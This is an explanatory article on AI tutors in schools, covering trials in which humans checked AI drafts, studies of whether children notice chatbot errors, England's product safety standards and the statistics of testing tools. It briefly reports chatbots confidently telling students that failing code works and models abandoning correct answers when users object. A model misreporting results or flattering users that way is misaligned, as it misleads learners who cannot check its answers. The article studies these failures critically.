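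Teachers also had time to notice things that a tutor with 11 seconds might let through. They objected to half a coin, a driver breaking the speed limit, a shopping trip for curtain rods and a problem about tracking someone's weight. They had two hours of training and explained their choices to researchers as they worked, which encouraged care.

Some odd details still reached pupils. One pupil questioned the price of headphones, writing that they "aren't usually that much on TikTok shop". Teachers who didn't know a price or a game sometimes asked ChatGPT about it, which made their check only as reliable as the tool they were checking. Walkington and colleagues warn that involving a teacher doesn't guarantee that the teacher will examine the output critically, or that doing so will work.

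The best-known example from this research comes from Aniefuna's news article *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* Aniefuna reports that when the AI was asked for a livelier lesson on circles, radius and diameter, it suggested Minecraft, where nearly everything is made of square blocks. The maths problems in the published study came from units on proportion, percentages and algebra, so the suggestion may have come up elsewhere in the team's work.

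Minecraft is popular with children, and players can build rough circles out of blocks, so a hurried teacher could easily approve the idea. But a block circle 20 units across has an outline of 80 units, counted along the edges of the blocks, while a true circle of that width measures about 63 around. Smaller blocks make the shape look rounder but don't shorten the outline. Pupils who divided the distance around by the distance across would calculate pi as 4.

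A teacher can catch this before the lesson so that no pupil sees it. But teachers can't check a chatbot's replies to pupils' questions in advance, so a school that uses live AI tutoring still has to decide who, if anyone, reads them.

### What the trial says about an AI tutor on its own

No pupil in the Eedi trial used LearnLM without a tutor checking it. The reader who criticised the ratio lesson pointed out that these pupils in effect had two tutors. Their results, including the 5.5-point advantage, therefore come from the AI and the tutor together. *Research Notes*, from the Stanford research group SCALE, nevertheless concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". Eedi's chief executive, Ben Caulfield, called the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely match one-to-one tutoring. His colleague Craig Barton more accurately described it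 as a small first study that isn't definitive proof.

The drafts give some idea of what pupils would have seen without the tutors' checks. Tutors changed up to two messages per chat, mostly to fix the pace, wording or tone. At the rate of known errors, a class having 56 chats per lesson would see a factual error in about every other lesson. That is a good record, better than many people would expect from a 2025 model.

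This result is still hard to extend to a tool whose messages nobody checks, because every draft continued a conversation that a tutor had already corrected where necessary. Without the tutor, LearnLM would have had to build on its own mistakes, and it would have asked an annoyed pupil another question instead of letting them go. One of the system prompt's sample replies for rude pupils, "please remember you are speaking to a real person!", would also have been false.

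The set-up also made errors less likely. LearnLM received the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's probable misconception, and it handled one multiple-choice question at a time. A general chatbot that answers whatever a child types has none of these advantages.

Eedi's second trial won't settle the question, because tutors check every message in both AI groups. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) is the registered plan for the trial, which uses an independent maths test to compare two versions of the AI tutor with a human tutor and with standard materials. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the trial began in April 2026 with 1,525 pupils, and results were due that summer. They do not seem to have been published yet.

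Eedi eventually wants the AI to work alone and alert a human moderator when a conversation goes off track. This would cut costs sharply and should flag pupils who are angry or upset. It is less likely to flag a pupil who politely accepts a wrong explanation, because nothing in that conversation looks unusual.

A larger trial in 28 British schools comes closer to testing this arrangement. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes an AI tutor that starts a conversation after a wrong answer, with a human tutor joining when a pupil asks for help. The registration doesn't mention anyone approving the AI's messages first. About 15,000 pupils are due to take part, and the teaching runs until June 2027. The trial compares year groups that have Eedi with year groups that don't, so it can show whether the whole package raises maths scores, but it can't isolate the effect of removing the check.

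## Whether children notice when the AI is wrong

When nobody checks an AI tutor's messages, the pupil has to catch its mistakes, and many children don't expect any. Ava, a nine-year-old fifth-grader who tried the ChatGPT helpers in the study by Dangol and colleagues, thought that if AI did your homework, it "won't have any wrong answers". Older pupils can also miss errors that look absurd to an adult. A teacher told The New York Times about American eighth-graders, usually 13 or 14, who were researching prophets online. They wrote down a claim from their search results, which were partly written by AI, that "the Christian prophet Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts".

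Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retell that story in *AI just keeps guessing* to explain why they built AI Puzzlers, a game in which children watch an AI fail at something they can do themselves.

### Puzzles that children solved and the AI did not

Twenty-one children aged 6 to 11 tried the game at a University of Washington summer camp, although the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's article gives the age range as 6 to 12. They worked in groups of four or five, with two adults in each group, over two 90-minute sessions. All the children had helped researchers design technology before, so they were probably more willing than most children to disagree with an adult or a computer.

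The game has 12 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection designed to test how well AI can reason. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The player works out the rule from these examples and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the tallest bar turns blue and the shortest turns red. Here is a made-up grid of that kind, with 5 for a grey square and 0 for an empty one:

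```
0 0 0 0 0
5 0 0 0 0
5 0 0 0 5
5 0 5 0 5
```

The bars are three, one and two squares high, so the left bar, which is the tallest, should turn blue and the middle bar, which is the shortest, should turn red. Hana, aged eight, and Juno, aged seven, solved the real puzzle by comparing heights, but OpenAI's GPT-4o got it wrong.

The comparison was less even than it looked, because GPT-4o received the grid as rows of numbers instead of a picture. A child sees a tall bar as one object, but in the text the bar is a 5 repeated at the same position in several rows, so comparing heights requires lining up the rows and counting. Format made a large difference when models repaired Scratch programs, and it may have mattered here too.

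Before the AI's first attempts, the children were confident it would succeed. One group of four agreed that it could solve a puzzle because the puzzle was easy, and Mara, aged six, added that "AI kind of knows everything". When the wrong grid appeared, they burst out laughing. By the tenth puzzle, Hana was predicting that the AI would be faster than the children but wrong.

Even children who couldn't yet read fluently had little trouble seeing these errors. But the study doesn't give a detection rate for each child. The game would also mark the AI's answer on request, and after nine failures a child could predict a tenth without looking at the grid.

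### Asking for explanations and giving hints

The children could also ask GPT-4o to explain its answer. Hana pointed out that one explanation had nothing to do with the pattern beside it and said, "It's like someone who is not listening."

Errors in the text were harder to catch. In another group, GPT-4o wrote that it had turned the middle cells teal and kept the corners white, to make "a frame of teal around a white center". This explanation contradicts itself, because a centre made of teal cells can't be white. Finn, aged ten, saw that the grid was wrong but thought "the explanation is right". Noa, aged eleven, noticed that the corners should have been teal.

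In the second session, the children typed hints. One group was working on a puzzle in which each colour alternates with grey:

| Hint | Result |
|---|---|
| Make a pattern of the colours and grey | Wrong arrangement |
| The same, with "alternating" added | "Kind of alternating", according to one child |
| The same, with a white background | No white background |
| Exactly the same hint again | Nearly right, but yellow was missing |
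| The same, with all the colours listed | Still wrong |

GPT-4o came closest when the children repeated a hint without changing it. Juno clicked the button repeatedly and showed that the answers varied between attempts regardless of the hints, so a better grid after a new hint may have been luck. Finn's group saw an improvement without any hint. Finn suggested that the AI was learning, but the third attempt was worse than the second.

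Dangol and colleagues don't report how often hints led to a correct solution, and neither of the two attempts they describe in detail succeeded. In one, the children asked for a "donut shape" around the colours. They understood what this meant, but GPT-4o did not produce the right grid. To find out whether hints helped, researchers would need to run each one many times and compare the results with attempts that had no hint.

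The children drew broad conclusions about AI. Hana said that "AI just keeps guessing", and Zayn, aged nine, said it "doesn't have the same mind as us". Noa thought AI had only the information it was given, while people could draw on other experiences. "Guessing" fairly describes answers that change with every click, but it would mislead children about the tasks that GPT-4o did well.

Dangol and colleagues also report that the children gave more sophisticated explanations when they were offering hints than when they only watched. The hints always came in the second session, so practice could account for some of the difference. The researchers did not test whether the children became better at spotting mistakes outside the game.

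### Errors that are easy to see and errors that are not

The children could spot the AI's errors on the puzzles because they had already solved them and only had to compare its grid with the correct one on the screen. In most schoolwork, pupils ask because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to check the AI's response against. Dangol and colleagues cite earlier research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily caught ChatGPT's mistakes about them.

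In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) examined feedback on a mock statistics exam that 70 university students took in Munich in January 2024. GPT-4, now long out of date, had the lecturers' correct solutions and commented on each answer. Of its 2,389 comments, 167 (7.0%) contained an error.

Some of these errors were easy to spot. GPT-4 marked ten students wrong for writing that holiday spending rose by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, because the answer was 30 cents. In a question about owning dogs and cats, it added birds and fish.

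Other errors were convincing but false explanations, which Herklotz and colleagues describe as "silently" introducing wrong concepts. In 30 comments, GPT-4 treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household had children, as the number of children. If the figure for that variable were −200 euros, it would mean that households with children spend 200 euros less than those without, however many children they have. On GPT-4's reading, a family with three children would spend 600 euros less. A student just learning the difference could not tell from the wording that the explanation was wrong.

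Students who answered wrongly most needed accurate feedback but were less likely to get it. The published percentages imply an error in about 11% of the comments on wrong answers, compared with 2.6% of those on right answers. These students also have less basis for questioning a bad comment than students who answered correctly, because they have just shown a gap in their knowledge of the topic.

Herklotz and colleagues sorted the errors by their likely effect but did not test which ones students noticed. Students received an average of two to three faulty comments each, yet 93% of those surveyed found the feedback useful. Most of the comments were right, so that rating may be fair, but it shows that student satisfaction is a poor way to find errors.

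An error can also be obvious to one student and persuasive to another. A confident student will ignore the 30 cents, but an unsure one may conclude that 0.3021 euros was wrong. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes an example with adults, from an exercise designed to make GPT-3.5 fail. After several bad answers, the chatbot told one student that the faulty code had no errors, so the exercise had no solution. The student closed the session. The chatbot assured other students that their code would work after the test software had already shown that it didn't.

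Arguing with the chatbot is not a reliable check either. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students who tried to correct an AI sometimes got the same error back and sometimes got an apology. Models also abandon correct answers when a user objects, so an apology can feel like success even when the student was wrong. The students mostly described errors they could look up, such as invented references, and their self-reports leave out any errors they missed.

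### The triangle that looked wrong and the pentagon that looked right

Pupils can also compare an AI's work with their own in ordinary lessons. For *Talking with Cody*, Mørch, Andersen and Tjønn filmed three boys in a Norwegian ninth-grade maths class, where pupils are about 14. The class used a "turtle", an on-screen pointer that draws as it follows commands to move and turn. Pupils first wrote their own program, then asked Cody, a chatbot their municipality had adapted from GPT-4o.

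The boys wanted a right-angled triangle with a base of 150 and a height of 50. They had already drawn one, so they could see at once that Cody's code was wrong. At first they complained only that it was making "weird shapes", which gave the chatbot little information about the error. Later they identified that the height was missing and the top angle pointed the wrong way. One of them said, "Now I feel like we're the ones teaching Cody here."

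Mørch and colleagues think the main difficulty lay in how the boys specified the triangle. But on the usual reading, a right-angled triangle with that base and height has only one shape, apart from its mirror image, so the request contained enough information. A likelier source of trouble is the last corner. The angle inside the triangle there is 71.6 degrees, but the turtle has to turn by the rest of the half circle:

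180 − 71.6 = 108.4 degrees

A program that turned by 71.6 degrees would draw the last line in the wrong direction. Mørch and colleagues don't print Cody's code, so this may not be the error the boys saw. They also don't report whether Cody ever produced the right triangle.

The next day, the teacher mixed up the same two kinds of angle, and nobody seems to have noticed. The teacher told the boys to ask Cody which pentagon has equal angles of 72 degrees, but the angles inside a regular pentagon are 108 degrees, and 72 degrees is how far the turtle turns at each corner. The boys agreed with the teacher, and Mørch and colleagues repeat the mistake in their analysis. The drawing on the screen didn't reveal the error, because a turtle that turns by 72 degrees draws a regular pentagon.

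A visual check works when the misunderstanding changes the picture. Here the program was right but the description of it was wrong, so pupils would have had to measure an angle to notice the error. The study followed one group, which the researchers chose partly because the teachers expected the boys to be talkative. It did not count how many errors the group caught.

### Less trust or better judgement?

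Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, did count. They ran a workshop for 26 middle-school girls in two groups and showed them five screenshots of answers from an early version of ChatGPT. Each girl marked the answers as correct, incorrect or unsure before the researchers revealed the truth. Three of the answers were wrong, and these are the shares of girls who marked them correct:

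| Wrong answer | First group (14 girls) | Second group (12 girls) |
|---|---|---|
| A long multiplication | 36% | 67% |
| A list of research papers | 58% | 50% |
| Steps for adding a line break to a Google Docs comment | 79% | 67% |

Overall, the girls accepted wrong answers 59% of the time. Many believed them because of how they were presented. The Google Docs answer had numbered steps, the research papers had dates and plausible titles, and the multiplication answer included the working. These features make answers easier to check, but a model can include them just as easily when it is wrong.

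The paper gives ChatGPT's answer to 32,874 × 34,918 as 1147010. The correct answer is 1,147,894,332. Children could have spotted the error from the last digit, since 4 × 8 = 32 and the product must therefore end in 2. Some girls in the first group began redoing the calculation and others copied them, which probably explains why that group did better. Very few in the second group tried.

The girls became more critical after seeing the answers. One asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions "if it can't even do a multiplication problem". Solyst and colleagues call this a shift from overtrust to disillusionment, meaning a more realistic view of the technology. In the longer of the two workshops, the girls still later suggested using AI for therapy and to address world hunger and cancer.

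Whether their judgement improved is another matter. A girl could accept fewer wrong answers because she had learned to recognise them, or because she now doubted everything. These invented figures show the difference:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the workshop | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Afterwards, with less trust | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
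| Afterwards, with better judgement | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

In the second row, the girl's opinion of AI has fallen, but she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With an accurate chatbot, she would make more mistakes than before. If 190 of the chatbot's 200 answers were right, she would originally have made 25 mistakes, rejecting 19 right answers and accepting 6 wrong ones. Now she would make 79, nearly all by rejecting right answers.

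That tradeoff may still be worthwhile. Rejecting a right answer does little harm if she looks it up, while believing a false medical claim could do real harm. But the harm is greater if she stops using a tool that would have helped her.

Solyst and colleagues don't report how many girls accepted the two right answers, and they didn't test the girls again with new answers. Their results show that the girls' opinions changed, but not that they got better at judging answers. Because most of the answers in the game were wrong, a girl could have left believing that ChatGPT is wrong more often than right. That belief would be badly mistaken for most homework questions, especially with today's models.

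### Mistakes that researchers plant

Planting an error gives researchers more control, because they know where it is and can count how many children find it. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 American children aged 7 to 9 turned a favourite toy into a chatbot during a summer school. The children described the toy's job, personality and rules, and a small downloadable model, Llama 3.2 3B, generated its replies.

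Before a lesson called "AI Mistake Detectives", the teachers switched on a feature that altered facts in some of the toy's replies. The children had been reading *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, so they could check the replies against the book. The researchers give the example of "three apples" becoming "five apples", but both numbers are wrong because the caterpillar eats one apple in the book.

Xiao and colleagues aimed to study what children designed, how they tested it, and what they did when the toy didn't behave as expected, not to measure what share of planted errors the children caught. Across all kinds of mismatch, the children usually corrected the toy, kept trying or tested it again, and few went back to change its settings.

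A third of the messages in which children tested the chatbot were about the toy's identity and character. A child who has decided that a toy dog is shy can correct the chatbot without checking any facts, just as children could reject the Scratch assistant's ideas.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 76 children and another 39 pupils aged 10 to 18, who built chatbots on a fuller version of the software. This version also planted errors, and nothing on the screen revealed that it did. After the workshops, the older pupils rated themselves as more aware that AI can make things up. The researchers did not report how many of the planted errors these pupils found.

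The way both tools planted errors may also have taught children, wrongly, that good instructions ensure a chatbot tells the truth. Another model graded each child's instructions, and the tools altered facts only in chatbots with a low grade, so the planted errors stopped once a child had improved the instructions enough. One middle-school pupil added a rule to "always double-check information" after seeing many errors and found that it "helped a lot". Ozturk and colleagues treat this as a sign that pupils saw rules as a way to make a chatbot reliable. But the errors may have stopped because the software no longer planted them. Clearer instructions help a real chatbot in some ways, but they don't guarantee true answers.

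If researchers planted errors at random, regardless of what the child had written, they would avoid that problem and could calculate a detection rate. Neither study was set up to measure whether the errors changed what children later believed.

Ozturk and colleagues found a gap between what pupils knew and what they built. The workshops had taught pupils that a confident AI can be wrong, but they still tended to make their chatbots sound confident. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average confidence setting was 2.68 for the youngest children, 2.62 in middle school and 2.29 in high school. The age groups had different lessons and settings, so age may not explain the difference.

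Some pupils understood that a chatbot can sound confident and still be wrong. One middle-schooler built a chatbot to give wrong answers and turned its confidence "way up", but set a study helper's confidence to medium so that people could correct it. Of 34 hobby chatbots made by middle-schoolers, 10 were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. The maker of one of these called it "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was supposed to do.

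Survey answers about trust can be ambiguous. A child who ticks "I trust it" may mean that a chatbot tells the truth, that it is friendly or that it works as intended. Only the first belief is dangerous when the chatbot is wrong.

### How children treat an inaccurate machine

Long before chatbots, psychologists had a standard way of testing whether young children consider people's past mistakes when deciding whom to believe. As *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* explains, a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The child then sees unfamiliar objects and has to decide whose names for them to believe. Preschool children tend to choose the person who was right before.

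The test works for the same reason as AI Puzzlers. The child already knows what a ball is called, so they can easily spot the AI's mistakes and use them to judge answers that are harder to check.

Children seem to trust machines in broadly the same way they trust people. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) studied how preschool and school-age children gained, lost and regained trust while playing with either a person or a humanoid robot. The type of partner generally made no substantial difference. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which even very young children preferred a reliable computer to an unreliable one.

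Age has mixed effects on children's trust in machines. In other work that Ozturk and colleagues review, older children were less likely than younger ones to treat a machine as a social being, but more likely to trust its information. School-age children were also more sceptical than adults of robots that had been inaccurate, and this scepticism grew with age. Both findings can be true if older children trust machines more at first but lose that trust faster when they see mistakes.

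Children have difficulty noticing a chatbot's mistakes because it is rarely wrong about things they know. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) let 63 pupils at an American elementary and middle school ask a chatbot about space, shoes and dinosaurs for three to ten minutes. Most trusted it, and some tested it with questions they could already answer.

It is reasonable for children to test a chatbot with a few questions they can already answer, but such a short test often misses its mistakes. If a chatbot gets 7% of answers wrong, as GPT-4 did in the Munich exam, a child who asks five questions has about a 70% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.93^5). The real chance is probably higher, because questions a child can answer tend to be easy for the chatbot too. Correct answers about dinosaurs are therefore a poor reason for a child to trust the chatbot about fractions.

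A chatbot that admits doubt may help children avoid accepting its mistakes. Ozturk and colleagues cite an experiment in which learners were less likely to adopt wrong answers when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. They don't give the learners' ages, so the experiment may not have involved children. The chatbot also needs to express more doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it sounded equally doubtful about everything, pupils couldn't tell which answers to check.

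### Lessons that still work when the AI improves

AI Puzzlers relied on AI models failing at ARC puzzles. OpenAI's o3 was already better at them when the study appeared, and leading models now solve most puzzles of this kind. A class that played the game with a current model would mostly watch it succeed, and a child like Mara might leave more convinced that AI knows everything. Similarly, a pupil who tries the girls' long multiplication sum on a current chatbot will probably get the right answer and may decide that the teacher was out of date.

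In *Designing Interactive AI Literacy Systems that Support Children's Critical and Reflective Engagement*, Dangol (2026) suggests letting children compare older and newer models. This would show them how models improve, though they might conclude that the newest model never makes mistakes. Companies also withdraw old models, so a downloadable one, like the model behind the talking toys, is more reliable for this lesson. A school can keep its own copy, which will still make the same mistakes the following year.

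Solyst and colleagues used screenshots because the organisers didn't want live ChatGPT in the room. Teachers can keep using a screenshot of a wrong answer even after the model stops making that mistake. They should label each screenshot with the date and the model's name so that pupils don't mistake an old failure for a current one.

The checks that pupils learn matter more than the examples. "AI Mistake Detectives" taught four, which are not equally useful:

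| Check | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Look in the book | The book contains the answer | The question goes beyond the book |
| Ask again | The answer changes | The same mistake comes back |
| Notice how confident it sounds | The model is unsure only when it is likely to be wrong | The tone has been set separately, as in the pupils' own chatbots |
| Ask for an explanation | The explanation contradicts the answer | The explanation is wrong but plausible |

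Looking in the book is the strongest of these checks because it doesn't depend on the AI. In other subjects, pupils can run the program, check the last digit of a product, or measure the angle. A teacher can plant an error in a short text about something the class has just studied and ask pupils to find it with the source in front of them. This works however good the models become, because the teacher supplies the mistake. The teacher should correct the error before the lesson ends and make clear that the AI didn't produce it.

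Pupils can also attempt a task before they ask the AI, as they did in the puzzle game and the Norwegian maths class. If their answer differs from the AI's, they have a reason to look more closely, even if they don't yet know which is right. This takes more time, and it won't reveal an error that the pupil and the AI both make.

If every AI answer in a lesson is wrong, pupils can do well by rejecting everything. A better exercise would mix, say, eight right answers with two wrong ones, and take off marks for rejecting a right answer as well as for accepting a wrong one. Repeating it a few weeks later in another subject would show whether pupils had learned to check answers or only to distrust them.

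## England's product safety standards, and how to test a tool against them

England's government expects suppliers to look for an AI tool's mistakes before pupils use it. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) contains product safety standards, last updated on January 19, 2026, for AI tools in schools and colleges. The standards are mainly for developers and suppliers, though schools can also use them when choosing a tool. A supplier that builds on another company's model is still responsible for making sure the product meets them.

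### What the standards require

Tools that pupils use must "effectively and reliably" keep harmful or inappropriate content from them. The filter has to cover images as well as text, cope with misspellings, keep working throughout a long conversation and adjust to the pupil's age. The tool also has to record prompts and replies, and alert school staff when a pupil looks for or sees harmful material. The filtering rules don't cover tools for teachers, even though a teacher may show the output to a class.

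The rules on pupils' thinking are more specific. By default, a tool shouldn't give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them, and how often it does.

These rules would have excluded the plain chatbot that lowered exam scores in Turkey. But under the standards, a tool should also ask for the pupil's input before it gives an answer or explanation, which is poor advice when a child only needs to know where a Scratch block is. The department allows exceptions in "specific cases", but its only example is reviewing what pupils already know.

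To protect pupils' wellbeing, tools should have time limits that pupils can't bypass. They should also detect signs of distress and report them to the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. They should avoid flattery, phrases such as "I think", and characters with their own personalities, except in short role-play exercises. The American maths site with a cartoon version of the pupil's teacher would probably need a redesign to meet these standards.

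The department asks for "sufficient testing" with a realistic range of users and uses, repeated before each new version is released. It also says the product "should consistently perform as intended", but doesn't specify a number of tests or an acceptable failure rate.

The first version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), was much shorter:

| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
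| Name | Expectations | Standards |
| Filtering | Built in, or added on top by another product | Built in |
| Monitoring | Alerts and reports about harmful content | Also reports on time spent and on pupils handing over their thinking |
| Purpose | No separate section | Suppliers state the intended ages and uses, and support their claims with evidence |
| Thinking, social development, mental health and manipulation | No separate sections | Four new sections |
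| Testing | "Sufficient testing", including of new versions | Unchanged |

More than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions about AI before the standards were updated. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, writes that many of the changes reflect what the pupils said. Davies also suspects that many tools already in schools do not meet the standards.

### Do the standards bind anyone?

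The standards are guidance, so a supplier doesn't break the law just by failing to meet one, although some overlap with binding laws on data protection and online safety. Government statements can make them sound compulsory. In *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Bailey (2026) calls them safeguards that developers "must meet". The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025) tells school staff to "always follow" them.

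Suppliers can declare their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which makes an AI tool for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. The table is useful to a school, but it isn't an independent test.

A stricter system may be coming. On November 10, 2026, the department began consulting on a certification scheme for education technology that it would run itself. According to Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, suppliers could be legally required to take part if too few volunteer. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutors and would require products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

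During an earlier debate on a schools bill, the government rejected calls for clear standards for classroom technology and said only that it would "consider consulting" on certifying AI tools, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*.

The department's position on chatbots is also hard to follow. A week after the consultation opened, the education minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). Yet the department's standards list "personal tutors and chatbots" among the uses a supplier can declare. Waugh may have meant general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

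### Which failures the standards would catch

The standards are strongest on harmful content and on tutors that give answers away. They are much weaker on ordinary mistakes.

| Failure | Closest standard | Would it catch the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| A sexualised picture for a book report | Filtering | Yes, if someone tests the filter with harmless prompts |
| Portals in a simple maze | Performing as intended | Probably not |
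| A tutor that gives the answer at once | Pupils' thinking | Yes |
| A chatbot that skips a step the teacher required | Performing as intended | Only if the supplier's aims include following teachers' instructions |
| A story too hard for a seven-year-old | Stated age group, and performing as intended | Perhaps |
| Praise for a program that doesn't work | Manipulation, which includes flattery | Perhaps |
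| A Scratch block that points the wrong way | Performing as intended | Only if the supplier checks the advice |

None of the standards' sections is about accuracy. The section on manipulation rules out "deceiving or misleading the user" and showing unjustified confidence, but it lists these as manipulative or persuasive strategies. A tutor that mixes up two kinds of angle isn't using a strategy, so a supplier could reasonably argue that the section doesn't cover the mistake.

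The phrase "consistently perform as intended" is broad enough to cover almost any failure, which also makes it hard to enforce. If a supplier never wrote down how accurate its tutor should be, it is hard to show that the tutor falls short. The department could fix this by asking suppliers to publish an error rate for each subject and age group, along with the test that produced it.

Examples may settle some of the harder cases. The University of Oxford is developing an online guide with the department, and its *Call for Submissions* invites people to contribute imagined products and conversations that illustrate the standards.

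### Building a test

A tester first needs written criteria that two people would apply in the same way. "Is this suitable for children?" is too vague. These questions are easier to answer consistently:

| Kind of failure | Question for the person labelling the output |
|---|---|
| Unwanted content | Does the picture show anyone in underwear or a sexual pose? |
| Ignored constraint | The teacher allowed one question per reply. Does this reply ask more? |
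| Misleading guidance | Does the block exist in Scratch, and does it do what the tutor says? |

Anyone can answer the first two questions by looking at the output and the instructions. The third requires someone who knows Scratch or is willing to run the program.

The prompts should come from children where possible, since the German voice tutor did much worse with children than with an adult tester. A good test set therefore includes misspellings, one-word replies and questions such as "Make it bigger?" It also includes whole conversations, because a tutor may follow an instruction at first and stop following it later.

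The standards require a supplier to keep a record of prompts, which is its best source of children's wording. But they also require the supplier to get permission before using pupils' copyrighted work to improve a product, and for a child that means a parent's permission. A short reply such as "Yes" is surely not protected by copyright, but a story that a pupil pastes in may well be. It may be simpler to recruit some children, with their parents' consent, and record what they type while they try the tool.

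Outputs vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the tester should run important prompts many times, each in a new conversation.

People then label all the outputs, or they label a sample, check an LLM judge against those labels, and use it to label the rest. Some prompts should be harmless requests that an overly strict filter might block, such as a picture of a swimming lesson, because otherwise a tool that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

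### What 300 clean runs mean

Suppose a tester runs 300 prompts and finds no failures. The tool could still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

So a 1% failure rate would escape the test about one time in 20. Statisticians call 1% the upper 95% bound, and there is a simple approximation for it when a test of *n* runs finds no failures:

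upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a tool that handles 50,000 requests a day, the rule gives:

| Runs with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 5 |

The true number may be zero, but the test can't rule out the higher figures. If the tester finds one failure in 300 runs, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 790 failures a day.

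Tests for the most serious failures need to be much larger, because while 500 mazes with portals would be a nuisance, 500 sexualised pictures would be a scandal.

The rule also assumes that the labels are right. If the people or the judge labelling the outputs catch only 80% of failures, the bound for 300 runs rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Another assumption is that the runs are independent, and running the same prompt repeatedly can break it. If the words "long stockings" cause trouble, they will probably cause it on many runs, while a prompt about a red balloon may never fail. Thirty prompts run ten times each therefore provide less evidence about the overall rate than 300 different prompts. A standard correction is:

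effective runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per prompt, and *r* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different prompts) to 1 (identical). With ten runs per prompt and an *r* of 0.5, 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 5.5%. It is usually best to use many different prompts to estimate the overall rate, and to repeat the few that seem most likely to cause harm.

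### When the test prompts are the wrong ones

The 3 ÷ *n* rule applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 2% of children's requests describe a person's clothes, and the tool fails on a fifth of those but never on anything else. Its failure rate is 0.4%, or 200 failures a day out of 50,000 requests. A test with no descriptions of clothes would find no failures, however large it was. After 30,000 runs without a failure, a tester would calculate an upper limit of five failures a day, one-fortieth of the true number.

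Even a representative sample of children's requests could miss the problem. Of 300 prompts, only about six would describe clothes, and there would be a 30% chance of seeing no failures in the whole test. A tester who suspected clothes were risky could run 15 different prompts about them and have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. So it makes sense to test risky kinds of request separately, then combine the results, weighted by how common each kind is in real use.

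This only works for risks that someone has thought of. Teachers, parents and children are likely to think of different risks from a supplier's engineers, so it is worth asking them for prompts.

### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to one version of a tool. A new model, a longer system prompt or a stricter filter can fix one failure and introduce another, so the supplier should repeat the test after each change. The supplier should also record the date, the model's exact name and the settings, so that people can tell later which version was tested.

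Small differences between versions are hard to interpret. Suppose the old version failed 0 of 300 runs and the new one failed 3 of 300. If the update had made no difference, there would still be about a one in eight chance that all three failures came from the new version. The tester should read the three failures whether or not the difference is statistically significant, and rerun those prompts on both versions.

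Using the same prompts in every test makes the comparison fairer, but it also lets a developer fix the tool's responses to those prompts and little else. Keeping some prompts secret and adding new ones for each test makes this harder.

### Published tests and product ratings

Suppliers can start with *MinorBench*, a set of 299 handwritten prompts about subjects such as self-harm, drugs and sex. Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) published it after studying how pupils used and misused a chatbot in a middle school. They tested how well six language models, all now outdated, refused these requests. The results varied considerably with the model and the system prompt.

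*Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) has 200 prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. It draws on collections of prompts that researchers use to attack models, so it represents deliberate misuse better than what a child types while doing homework.

Both sets are useful for checking whether a tool refuses dangerous requests. Neither would have revealed the problem with the book cover, because that request was harmless and the right response was a suitable picture. A high score on either set also doesn't show whether a tutor follows a teacher's instructions or gets its maths right.

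Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the surveys of American children, assesses whole products. In August 2025 it rated AI assistants for teachers a moderate risk overall, after looking at Gemini in Google Classroom, MagicSchool, Curipod and Khanmigo's assistant for teachers. Testers requested behaviour plans for imaginary pupils, using 50 names common among white Americans and 50 common among Black Americans. Each plan could look reasonable on its own, and differences between the two groups became clear only when the testers compared them, so a teacher who requested a single plan would have had little chance of noticing.

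In September 2025, Common Sense Media rated the under-13 and teen versions of Gemini as high risk. It found that both seemed to be the adult product with extra safety features. Ratings like these are easy for parents to use, and they cover things that a set of test prompts leaves out. But a school can't use them to work out how often a tool fails, and Google has released newer models since then.

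### Who should do the testing

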